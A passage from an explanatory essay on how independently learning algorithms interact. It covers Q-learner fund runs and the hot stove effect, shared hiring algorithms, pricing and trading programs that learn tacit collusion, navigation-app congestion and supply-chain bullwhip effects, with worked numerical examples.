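| 0.56 to 0.76 | None | All | Some, fewer as *θ* rises |
| 0.76 to 0.85 | None | All or nearly all | None |
| Above 0.85 | None | Falling towards none | None |

Without default risk, the Q-learners switched together from redeeming to staying when fundamentals reached about 0.558, so they ran needlessly only between 0.50 and 0.558. At that threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if every other active investor decided by coin toss. With default risk, the Q-learners ran even when fundamentals were strong. At 0.8, for example, they redeemed for a certain 1, although staying would have paid 1.6 on average if nobody had left.

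### The hot stove effect

The cause is what the organisation theorists Denrell and March called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. A learner that stops trying an action after a bad result also stops collecting evidence that could correct its estimate.

The update rule shows how this happens. At *θ* = 0.8, staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, as long as the others stay. Suppose a learner has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row would lower the estimate to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the learner now redeems. If it randomly tried staying again and received 2, the estimate could rise back above 1, but it makes very few random tries late in training. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but a learner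 encounters each level of *θ* thousands of times.

Each learner that leaves also makes staying worse for the rest. Once the other 29 redeem, staying at 0.8 pays 1.05 on average, which is still slightly better than redeeming, but a single default is now enough to lower the estimate to 0.94. All 30 learners can therefore get stuck redeeming, which is bad for each of them. Pricing programs that learn to collude also coordinate, but they benefit from it.

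Anand and colleagues varied the set-up to check the explanation. When a default paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the highest *θ* at which learners ran fell by about 0.2. When learners gave less weight to each new result, the run started later. At *θ* = 0.8 they first learned to stay and then drifted back to redeeming. In another test all 50 investors were active and the fund could run out of cash, so redeeming was no longer safe either. The learners ran at values of *θ* up to about 0.95. Constant random exploration should keep the estimates closer to the truth, but the economists consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

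The language models avoided this trap because they calculated average payoffs from the rules instead of learning from their own losses. In the middle range, though, they disagreed about what the others would do. Some assumed everyone would settle on the better joint outcome, and stayed. Others assumed the worst, or treated the rest as equally likely to go either way, and redeemed. They were copies of one model with the same instructions and deliberate randomness set to zero, but tiny numerical differences still made their reasoning diverge.

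Sharing a model does not guarantee that agents will make the same decision. Agents can also make the same decision after learning separately, as the Q-learners did when they all ran even though each had built its own table.

This changed when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*. All of them then reasoned that investors would redeem below some threshold, and their decisions came close to the theory. In one such round, at *θ* = 0.55, 14 copies stayed and 16 redeemed because their readings differed. Inaccurate private readings made the Q-learners redeem more than the theory predicts, but when there was no default risk, the readings also kept them from all redeeming at once.

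### What a stylised game can show about markets

The game shows that a run can happen without panic or any plan to leave before the others. Because the economists controlled everything else, they could trace the run to how the programs learned, which would be nearly impossible with real trading data.

The result is less clearly about interaction, because part of the fault lies in the individual learner. A single Q-learner in a fund that sometimes defaults can make the same mistake, so a tester who trained one alone for long enough could catch it. The rules of Eisen's booksellers, by contrast, looked sensible in isolation. Interaction still makes the run on the fund worse, since each departure lowers the payoff from staying, and the learners' common design makes them err in the same direction.

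The learners also had less information than a real investor would. Someone who sells a fund can look up its price a year later and see what they would have earned by keeping it. A Q-learner in this game learns only from the payoff of the action it took. Firms that train on historical prices can calculate the payoffs of both selling and keeping the fund, which would probably remove much of the hot stove effect.

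Real markets also have far fewer crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a count in which a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis one year in 43. A model trained on such a record may instead underestimate the danger. The game is therefore better evidence that learners with the same design can share an error than that they will be too cautious.

The game also has no market price and no bargain hunters who might buy what the fund has to sell. The experiment had no human participants, so it compares programs with economic theory and not with people, who also start runs. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik lists mixtures of AI types and connected funds among the next things to study. Both could matter a lot. In a mixed group, a few investors who reason well might stop a run,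 or the learners might run anyway and leave those investors with the losses.

Danielsson and Uthemann studied the same question theoretically in a 2025 paper on AI and financial crises. According to Anand and colleagues' summary, AI's speed, skill at processing information and reliance on common data can make markets shift from calm to crisis more abruptly. This is plausible given August 2007, but the result is again about a model of markets.

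### Whether similar learned models already run markets

These results would be more urgent if learned models already did most of the trading. In a bulletin about their experiment, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues write that algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. They cite Foucault and colleagues for the figure.

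The 60–70% figure probably includes programs that don't learn. HEC Paris' *Algorithmic Trading Is Reshaping Financial Markets*, a summary of Foucault's research, refers more broadly to "automated strategies" that dominate trading volumes. In 2010 the SEC noted that estimates for high-frequency trading alone were typically at least half of US share volume. That share is therefore about what one would expect for all automated trading, including fixed rules such as the 9% setting in the flash crash. The bulletin gives no breakdown, so the figure is safer as an upper limit on trading by programs that learn than as an estimate of it.

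Machine learning is common in trading. *The Future of AI in Capital Markets*, by Adrian, Mosk and Wu, describes its broad deployment over the past two decades, and Foucault and colleagues report that fund managers use it to find trading signals and brokers use it to refine execution algorithms. Adoption still seems uneven. Markets Media's *AI is Growing on Buy-Side Equity Trading Desks* (2025) covers a North American survey of traders at firms that invest money, as opposed to brokers and dealers. Only 15% had built internal AI technology into how they execute trades, and another quarter planned to within a year. The survey counts traders rather than trading volume and leaves out firms such as high-frequency market makers, so it can't show how much trading relies on machine learning overall.

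Machine-learning trading systems also differ in what they learn from. A model that forecasts tomorrow's prices from past data and passes its forecast to a fixed trading rule doesn't learn from the results of its own trades, so it can't develop the hot stove effect as the Q-learners did. It could still make the same forecasting errors as its rivals, as the funds of 2007 probably did with simpler statistics.

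The share of trading that uses learned models is also weak evidence of how similar those models are. Sometimes new data makes decisions less alike. Foucault and colleagues describe a study of more than two million Chinese firms that borrowed from traditional banks and from Ant Group, a technology company that uses machine learning in its lending. Bank lending followed local house prices, whereas Ant's lending mainly followed each firm's own sales. Ant's models therefore removed one common influence on who gets credit, although a fault in them could affect all of Ant's borrowers at once.

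There is evidence that automated trading is widespread, that much of it uses some machine learning, and that overlapping models have caused at least one serious episode. The evidence does not show that similar self-taught programs already make most trading decisions.

### Hiring, and people whom every system rejects

Monoculture can do harm even where there is no market that could crash. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study employers who choose between their own reviewers and a common ranking algorithm. They prove that employers as a group can make worse hires when they all use the algorithm than when they use their own reviewers, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single reviewer.

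A simpler case than theirs shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is worth 10 to whichever firm hires her, and the other two are worth nothing. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. A human reviewer ranks the good applicant first 75% of the time and last otherwise, and the two firms' reviewers err independently. The algorithm ranks her first 90% of the time and last otherwise, but gives both firms the same ranking.

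With human reviewers, nobody hires her only if both miss her, which happens 6.25% of the time. The expected total value of the two hires is 9.375. With the shared algorithm, nobody hires her 10% of the time, and the expected total drops to 9.

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses a reviewer, the firm's expected value is 5.63 with the algorithm and 4.69 with a reviewer. If the rival uses the algorithm, the values are 4.50 and 4.13. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 4.50 each, less than the 4.69 each would get if both used reviewers.

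The firms would do better by sharing the algorithm if it missed the good applicant less than 6.25% of the time. If they instead used two algorithms that each missed her 10% of the time, with independent errors, both would miss her only 1% of the time. An employer that measures only its own hires cannot tell whether a shared system's extra accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion.

When firms share an algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected by all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation. They compare how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems erred independently. In the hiring case, both firms use an algorithm that misses the good applicant 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss the applicant 1% of the time. Because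 they share the algorithm, both do so 10% of the time, ten times as often. In the paper's experiments, which included prediction tasks built from US census data, training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services that classify images, speech and text, and found inputs that every available service got wrong. Improvements to individual services over time rarely reduced these joint failures. A customer who switched suppliers after an error would often have encountered the same error again.

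Some joint failure is unavoidable, because a blurred photograph is hard for any system. Models failing together more often than they would if their errors were independent therefore does not prove that the companies used the same data or methods. But difficulty may not explain all joint failures, because Toups and colleagues found racial disparities in the models' results on images of skin conditions that did not appear in human doctors' answers.

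Misreading a photograph is also much less serious than shutting someone out of a career, and these studies did not follow job applicants from one employer to the next. That would be difficult because each employer sees only its own decisions. If every employer rejected an applicant for the same mistaken reason, each one's records would show only an ordinary rejection.

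## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to collude

Programs that learn separately can also settle on behaviour that benefits all of them and harms everyone else. In a cartel, rival firms agree to keep prices high. Competition law mainly targets the agreement, because people rarely manage to keep prices high without one. Economists have asked whether programs that set prices by trial and error could keep them high without any agreement. Each program would optimize only its owner's profit, and the customers' losses would be an externality.

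Two competing shops can both keep prices high out of self-interest, even if their owners have never spoken. A shop that undercuts its only rival wins extra customers until the rival responds. If the rival cuts its own price at once and prices stay low for a while, the first shop may lose more than it gained. When both shops face that prospect, neither has a reason to undercut. Economists call this tacit collusion. They usually reserve the term for prices kept high by such a threat, because badly designed programs could also charge too much by mistake.

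### A pricing game with two learners

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning programs could arrive at such a threat by themselves. In their main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, both programs choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first firm is

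exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1),

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Firms that cared only about the current period would both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. With 1,000 potential customers, each firm earns 223 per period at the competitive price and 337 at the monopoly price.

Each program's only input is the pair of prices from the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from, a table of 3,375 estimates. The programs start without any knowledge of demand and cannot exchange messages. After each period, a program updates one entry:

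new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

The last term makes collusion possible because it includes the later effects of a price cut in the cut's estimated value. Suppose both programs have been charging 1.78 and one randomly tries 1.58. Its profit rises for that period. But if the other program tends to respond with a low price, the new situation has a low estimated value, which lowers the estimate for undercutting. The other program benefits from responding, since it would keep losing customers at 1.78. After enough updates, the two tables together deter undercutting as a threat would, although neither program has any representation of why the other's price changes.

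Calvano and colleagues measured the pricing algorithms' profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). The average was 85% in the main experiment, and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and random exploration. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

They then forced one of the two trained programs to cut its price for a single period and let both continue by their learned rules. The table below shows the average prices after a cut to 1.58 in runs that had settled on 1.78. The profits are calculated from the demand formula, again with 1,000 potential customers.

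| Period | Price of the program forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program forced to cut | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 323 | 323 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 355 | 214 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 249 | 255 |

The forced price cut brought in an extra 32 but led to a loss of 74 in the next period alone. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall.

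Smaller cuts gave clearer evidence of punishment. After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs lowered their prices to about 1.55 before prices recovered. If they had only been returning to their usual prices, they would have raised them from 1.74.

### Poor learning, long training and other doubts

High prices in a simulation can mean that the programs learned badly rather than learned to collude. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners held back output, which keeps prices high, even when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran their own programs without memory, and profits fell close to the competitive level. When they instead sharply reduced the weight on future profits, the programs reached only 16% on the profit scale, and the limited set of prices available to them could explain most of that.

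They also calculated the best reply to each trained program. In about half of the main experiment's runs, both programs were making that reply in the situations that arose. On average, the programs gave up only about 0.2% of their profit. Poor learning therefore explains little of the result in this game, though it matters much more in the trading experiments below.

Training time is a more serious problem. With mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation, which takes seconds.

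But the second reply works only if the training carries over to a new rival. When the economists paired each trained program with an unfamiliar one, the average on the profit scale fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. A tester who briefly ran one trained program against an unfamiliar one would therefore see mostly competitive prices.

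The results may also depend on the learning rule. Both firms used the same kind of program, and Calvano and colleagues leave open whether different kinds would coordinate as easily. Collusion was also harder when another firm entered and left the market at random. The programs then fell below 60% on the profit scale, and a sizable fraction of price cuts became profitable. The experiment shows that simple learners can collude without instructions, but how often they would do so in practice depends on software that firms keep secret.

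### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can compare prices. Pricing programs can use the same data to track competitors' prices. Pricing software that its sellers describe as AI became widely available to German stations in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for an effect in price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: the number of daily price changes, the size of those changes, and the speed of its response to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks came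 within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met the test, mostly in mid-2017.

Stations that adopted the software might also differ from those that didn't. For example, a new manager might buy the software and raise prices for unrelated reasons. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software. A high share suggests that headquarters was helping stations buy it, and that help should affect whether a station adopts but not its local market.

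Margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, rose by about 9% on average after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, if both adopted, but did not change if only one did.

Better forecasts of costs or demand do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station with no rivals. Two other findings fit tacit collusion. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise.

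The weakest part of the study is how it infers adoption. The breaks it relies on are changes in pricing, so a brand that changed its pricing policy everywhere could be mistaken for one that had bought software. The brand-level comparison would not remove this error, because it uses the same inferred dates. In a summary with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe a later version that replaced the measure of size with responses to oil prices and local weather. That version classified only about 20% of stations as adopters and found an average rise in margins of about 15%.

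The result for small markets changed less between versions. An earlier draft by Assad and her co-authors put the rise at 28% where both stations adopted. The later version put it at almost 40% in areas with two or three stations, if all of them adopted. The same condition, that every station adopts, appears in the final paper, published in 2024.

Even if the adoption dates are right, the data cannot show that the programs learned to collude. A fixed rule that matches every price cut would also discourage undercutting. Stations may also have used the same supplier, since Harrington (2024) reports that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov say that researchers cannot observe which program each station used, and that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. The study is good evidence that widespread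 adoption can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence for any particular mechanism.

### Two routes to collusion among traders

Long training matters less in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in days. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Noise traders also place orders for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Other investors respond to the price but not to news about the value, and a market maker sets the price.

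The speculators face a problem like the two shops', but they compete through the size of their orders. In a simplified example, suppose a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares that speculators buy raise the price by $1. If two speculators compete, each buys about 3,333 shares and makes about $11,100. If both limited themselves to 2,500 shares, each would make $12,500. But if only one did, the other could buy 3,750 shares and make about $14,100, while the first would make about $9,400.

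In the simulations, the programs learned to trade less aggressively in two ways. The first was by punishing aggressive trading, which they learned to do when there was little noise and prices could stray from the asset's value. No program received the others' orders as input, but a large unexpected price move was a sign that one of them had traded aggressively. After such a move, they all traded aggressively, which reduced profits for all of them.

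Dou and colleagues proved that such a threat could not sustain collusion, even among perfectly rational traders, when noise was high or prices tracked value closely. In those conditions the programs still made more than competitive profits, because of the same hot stove effect that caused the run on the simulated fund. Large orders have more variable results, so they are more likely to produce a series of bad losses that makes a program give them up. A lucky streak has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing large orders and later results average it out.

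| | Learned punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Little noise, prices loosely tied to value | Much noise, or prices closely tied to value |
| Why programs hold back | Aggressive trading sets off aggressive trading by others | Unlucky losses have eliminated large orders |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profits | More collusion | Little change |
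| Who mainly pays | Investors who do not respond to news about value | Noise traders |

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein calls two ways that trading algorithms come to collude "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and markets less liquid.

Programs that share a learning bias can all make more money, even if the bias would reduce the profit of a program that had it alone. In the simplified example, a speculator who always bought 2,500 shares would make about $9,400 against a well-adjusted rival, less than the $11,100 from competing properly. If both had the same bias, each would make $12,500, and owners who judge their programs by profit would have little reason to fix it.

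All the speculators in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. They also argue that firms would keep to similar, basic programs, because an upgrade by one would provoke upgrades by the rest until nobody made much profit. This argument is not very convincing, because a firm with a better program would profit until its rivals caught up, so they assume much of the restraint they are trying to explain.

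Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement and the Wharton paper says there is none. For learned punishment, this is mostly a dispute about terms, because a threat keeps profits high as it would in a cartel. The objection is stronger for learning bias, where no program responds to another's aggressive trading, but the other traders lose money in both cases.

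It is also unclear how far these results apply to real markets. The simulated market may differ from a real one, where competing programs vary and new firms can enter. Goldstein points out that algorithms, unlike people, cannot behave differently because they are in a laboratory, but also says that nobody has data on which traders use which algorithms. As of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit their paper.

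### Speculators that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same three economists, describes manipulation in a market that includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. If speculators buy enough to push the price to $113, these investors may drive it up to $118. The speculators can then sell to them before the price returns to $110. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

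Coordinating a bubble is harder than holding back. Once the price reaches $118, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If one refuses to join at the start, no large bubble forms, so the others can do little to punish it. Even so, when feedback trading was strong, the simulated speculators learned to create bubbles and profit from them without communicating, which made prices more volatile.

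These speculators had explicit planning modules that estimated how today's trades would change later conditions. The simpler programs in the earlier paper only adjusted to past results, so Goldstein calls them reactive. In the new market, reactive programs did not follow the same path.

The trading programs fall outside the definition of a narrow optimizer because, although they pursued one target in one domain, they also had a partial model of the market. They were not general agents either, since they could only trade. The study is therefore evidence about what planning adds to an otherwise specialised program, but it does not show that narrow learners can create bubbles together.

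### Shared rent software and the law

In the disputes over rent-setting software, the landlords bought from the same company, so nobody has to show that separate programs learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells pricing software to owners of US apartment buildings. The plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Guests brought a similar case against Las Vegas hotel operators over software called Rainmaker.

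When competitors coordinate through a shared supplier, lawyers call it hub-and-spoke collusion, with the supplier as the hub. A landlord with empty flats would normally cut the rent to attract tenants from the building next door. A pricing program that receives private data from both buildings and advises both owners could recommend that neither cut the rent. The program might only be calculating the most profitable rent for each client, and the owners would never need to speak to each other.

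The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and would let RealPage train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

Limiting firms' access to data does not always lower prices. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened because a firm that cannot follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price. Only one firm lost access, so the result is stronger evidence against uneven restrictions than against a rule for all firms.

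At least two states passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. New York barred residential landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners and recommends rents or lease terms. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It prohibits firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

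Broader restrictions could have drawbacks. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that automated pricing helps firms respond quickly to demand and allocate goods better. The German data give this some support, since the highest prices at stations without local competitors fell when those stations adopted the software.

The New York and California laws would probably not cover programs like the ones Calvano and colleagues tested. Those programs shared no supplier or private data, and each used only prices that its rival had already charged. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that decides on its own to use pricing software does not break competition law in most countries. They suggest that regulators test suspect programs in simulated markets and look for rules that punish price cuts. But because coordination among the trained programs was largely specific to each pair, a regulator would need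 to test the programs that compete with each other.

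## Congestion, over-ordering and synchronised demand in transport, supply chains and power grids

Pricing programs interact through customers' money, while navigation apps, ordering systems and car chargers interact through limited resources such as road space, stock and the capacity of a local cable. Each can serve its own driver, firm or household well while the group does worse. The loss is often easy to calculate in a simple model, but estimates for real cities and grids come mostly from simulations, and several of these leave out a reaction that would reduce the problem.

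### Two roads and a shortcut

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Drivers can choose a wide road, which always takes an hour, or a narrow one, which takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of them use it. The narrow road is never slower, so drivers who want the quickest trip all take it, and all of them spend an hour. If only half took it, they would need 30 minutes and the others would still need an hour. The average trip takes

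*x*² + (1 − *x*)

hours, which is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average travel time when drivers choose their own routes to the lowest possible average. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. Computer scientists have proved that it never exceeds 4/3 on any road network if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. It can be higher if travel times rise more steeply. For example, if the narrow road took *x*⁴ hours, the ratio would be about 2.15.

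Each driver on the narrow road slows down the others, an externality that the driver's own travel time does not include. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would correct it, because travel time plus the toll on the narrow road would then equal travel time on the wide road when exactly half the drivers used each. The drivers would gain nothing unless they got the toll money back, since each would still spend the equivalent of an hour in time and toll.

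Now suppose that half the drivers have never heard of the narrow road, so traffic happens to split in the best way. An app then tells everyone about the narrow road. The drivers who switch save no time, and those who already used it lose half an hour. The app's advice was still correct for each driver, because the narrow road was never the slower choice.

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose two routes cross a city, each with a narrow stretch and a wide one. The narrow stretch takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of all drivers using it, and the wide stretch always takes one hour. On one route the narrow stretch comes first, and on the other it comes last. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes an hour and a half. The city then builds a very fast link between the two narrow stretches. The first driver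 to use both needs only about an hour, so others follow. Once everyone does, each narrow stretch takes an hour and the trip takes two. No driver can save time by switching back alone, but closing the link would save everyone half an hour. A navigation app can have the same effect as a new road by revealing a little-known shortcut.

### What navigation apps do to a city

Real networks are more complicated, and apps can also move traffic onto roads with spare capacity. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes a simulation of the I-210 freeway in Pasadena, California, and the main streets to its north and south. As more drivers used routing apps, more of them left the freeway. At about 17% app use, the competing routes took equally long, which is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by being the only one to switch.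 The diverted traffic ended up on streets with lights and stop signs, which handle heavy flows less efficiently than a freeway. Route calculations also leave out the harm to residents of those streets.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for them from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. In each run, a chosen share of drivers followed one service's advice. The rest took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

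In heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use rose slightly when a few drivers used a navigation app. When all drivers used one, it fell by 4–7% in Milan and by 10–14% in Florence and Rome. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied more. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. In Rome, the benefit peaked at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service, and with Bing Maps emissions rose at higher adoption to 9.1% above their level without apps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the apps concentrated cars on lightly used major roads in Milan but added cars to already busy roads in Rome.

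TomTom's eco-routing service, which balances travel time against fuel use, followed a similar pattern. A route that saves fuel for one car may no longer save fuel when thousands take it.

These simulations probably overstate the concentration at high adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to the jams their own advice created in the simulation. A live app would send some drivers elsewhere. The study also measured emissions, not delay. In a Google simulation of traffic in Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, Google's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%.

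Live information can also cause problems. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) mathematically models a network in which the share of drivers sent down each route changes with traffic density. In this model, part of the traffic can get stuck in a growing queue at the entrance to the network.

People have also linked navigation apps to documented cases of local congestion. This congestion harms people on the affected streets, but it doesn't show whether the city as a whole lost time. An app could in principle help by coordinating drivers, sending some along a slower route for everyone's benefit. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services don't do this, because they cannot make drivers comply.

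### Drivers who overshoot

Pigou's and Braess's calculations assume that drivers settle on a route. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, asked whether drivers would settle if they learned by a standard rule called multiplicative weights. Every day, the longer a road took the day before, the more each driver lowers the probability of taking it. The driver then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

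There are two roads, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. Let *x* be the share of drivers on the first road today and *b* the share at which both roads take equally long. Tomorrow's share is

*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) × exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))).

The number *a* is larger when drivers react more strongly. It is also larger when there are more drivers, because any imbalance then produces a bigger difference in delay.

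If the two roads are identical, *b* = 0.5. Suppose 60% of drivers start on the first road. With *a* = 6, that road's share goes to 45%, 52% and 49%, and soon settles at 50%. With *a* = 10, it goes to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%, and ends up alternating between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The average delay is then about 50% higher than with an even split, because drivers leave the crowded road together and crowd the other one.

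Near the even split, the feedback gain is 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), which is −0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second. Because the gain is negative, a road with too many drivers today has too few tomorrow. The swings grow once *a* exceeds 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is 8 for identical roads. As demand rises further, almost everyone switches roads every day, and the average delay approaches twice the minimum.

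With unequal roads, higher demand eventually leads to chaos. If *b* = 0.7, the even flow becomes unstable at about *a* = 9.5. The share then alternates between two values, then cycles through four as demand rises, and at still higher demand it can follow sequences that never repeat. Two mornings with nearly the same traffic can then lead to very different traffic a few weeks later.

The price of anarchy in all these games is exactly 1, because the split at which both roads take equally long is also the best one. The 4/3 limit holds only for drivers who have reached an equilibrium, and these drivers never do, so it gives no protection here. The swings are also easy to miss in summary data. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share of drivers on the first road is still exactly *b*, so an average over many months would suggest a perfectly balanced network.

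This result is a theorem about a model and is not based on traffic data. In the model, all drivers react simultaneously to the same information, and their reactions never weaken with experience. Smaller reactions restore stability at any given level of demand, but with any fixed learning rate, the system becomes unstable when demand is high enough. Many real commuters stick to a route out of habit, which slows the response. An app that used the same data to redirect a large share of drivers at once would come closer to the model.

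### How a small change in sales becomes a large change in orders

Supply chains overshoot in a similar way because goods take time to arrive. Suppose a shop forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last five weeks' sales. Its supplier takes two weeks to deliver, so the shop tries to keep two weeks of forecast sales in stock or on order. One week it sells ten more units than usual. This raises the forecast by two units and the stock target by four, so the shop orders 14 extra units, ten to replace what it sold and four to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, and the shop orders four fewer units than it sells. The shop's orders therefore vary more than its sales.

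This growth in the variability of orders from the customer back to the factory is the bullwhip effect. With a lead time of *L* weeks and an average over *p* weeks, each order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest demand, minus *L*/*p* times the demand *p* weeks earlier. If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

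Chen and co-authors published this expression in 2000 as a lower bound, since a shop that also adjusts its safety stock adds more variation. With a two-week lead time (*L* = 2) and a five-week average (*p* = 5), the ratio is 2.12. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers it to 1.48, while keeping the five-week average and doubling the lead time to four weeks raises it to 3.88.

The effect compounds when each supplier applies the same rule to the orders it receives. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the variance is about 5.1 times that of customer demand at the second stage and almost 38 times at the fourth. If every stage instead forecast from what customers actually bought, and planned for the combined lead time below it, the ratio at the fourth stage would be about 9.3. Sharing sales data therefore removes much of the amplification in this model, but not all of it. (The calculation lets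 firms return surplus goods freely, which they usually can't.)

Part of the problem is that the shop mistakes random variation for a lasting change in demand. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) describes a base-stock policy, under which a firm orders enough to bring its stock, plus goods on order and minus unfilled customer orders, up to a fixed number. Such a firm orders exactly what its customers ordered, so the ratio is 1. But a fixed number works badly if average demand changes, and a firm cannot immediately tell a lasting change from a good week. Firms also amplify demand when they order in large batches, stock up during price promotions or exaggerate their orders during a shortage.

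### Learned agents in the beer game

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, puts these delays into a chain of four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides every week how much to order from the next, and pays for both unsold stock and late deliveries. The players cannot communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In the standard version, demand rises from four units a week to eight and then stays constant, but human teams still tend to produce large swings in orders upstream.

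Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models. Each model had only one job, though language models are not strictly narrow optimizers because they learn from text on many subjects. The study compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The supply chain was simulated for both groups.

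Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Newer models that reason before answering did better. Without any special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77%. The beer game is famous, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it.

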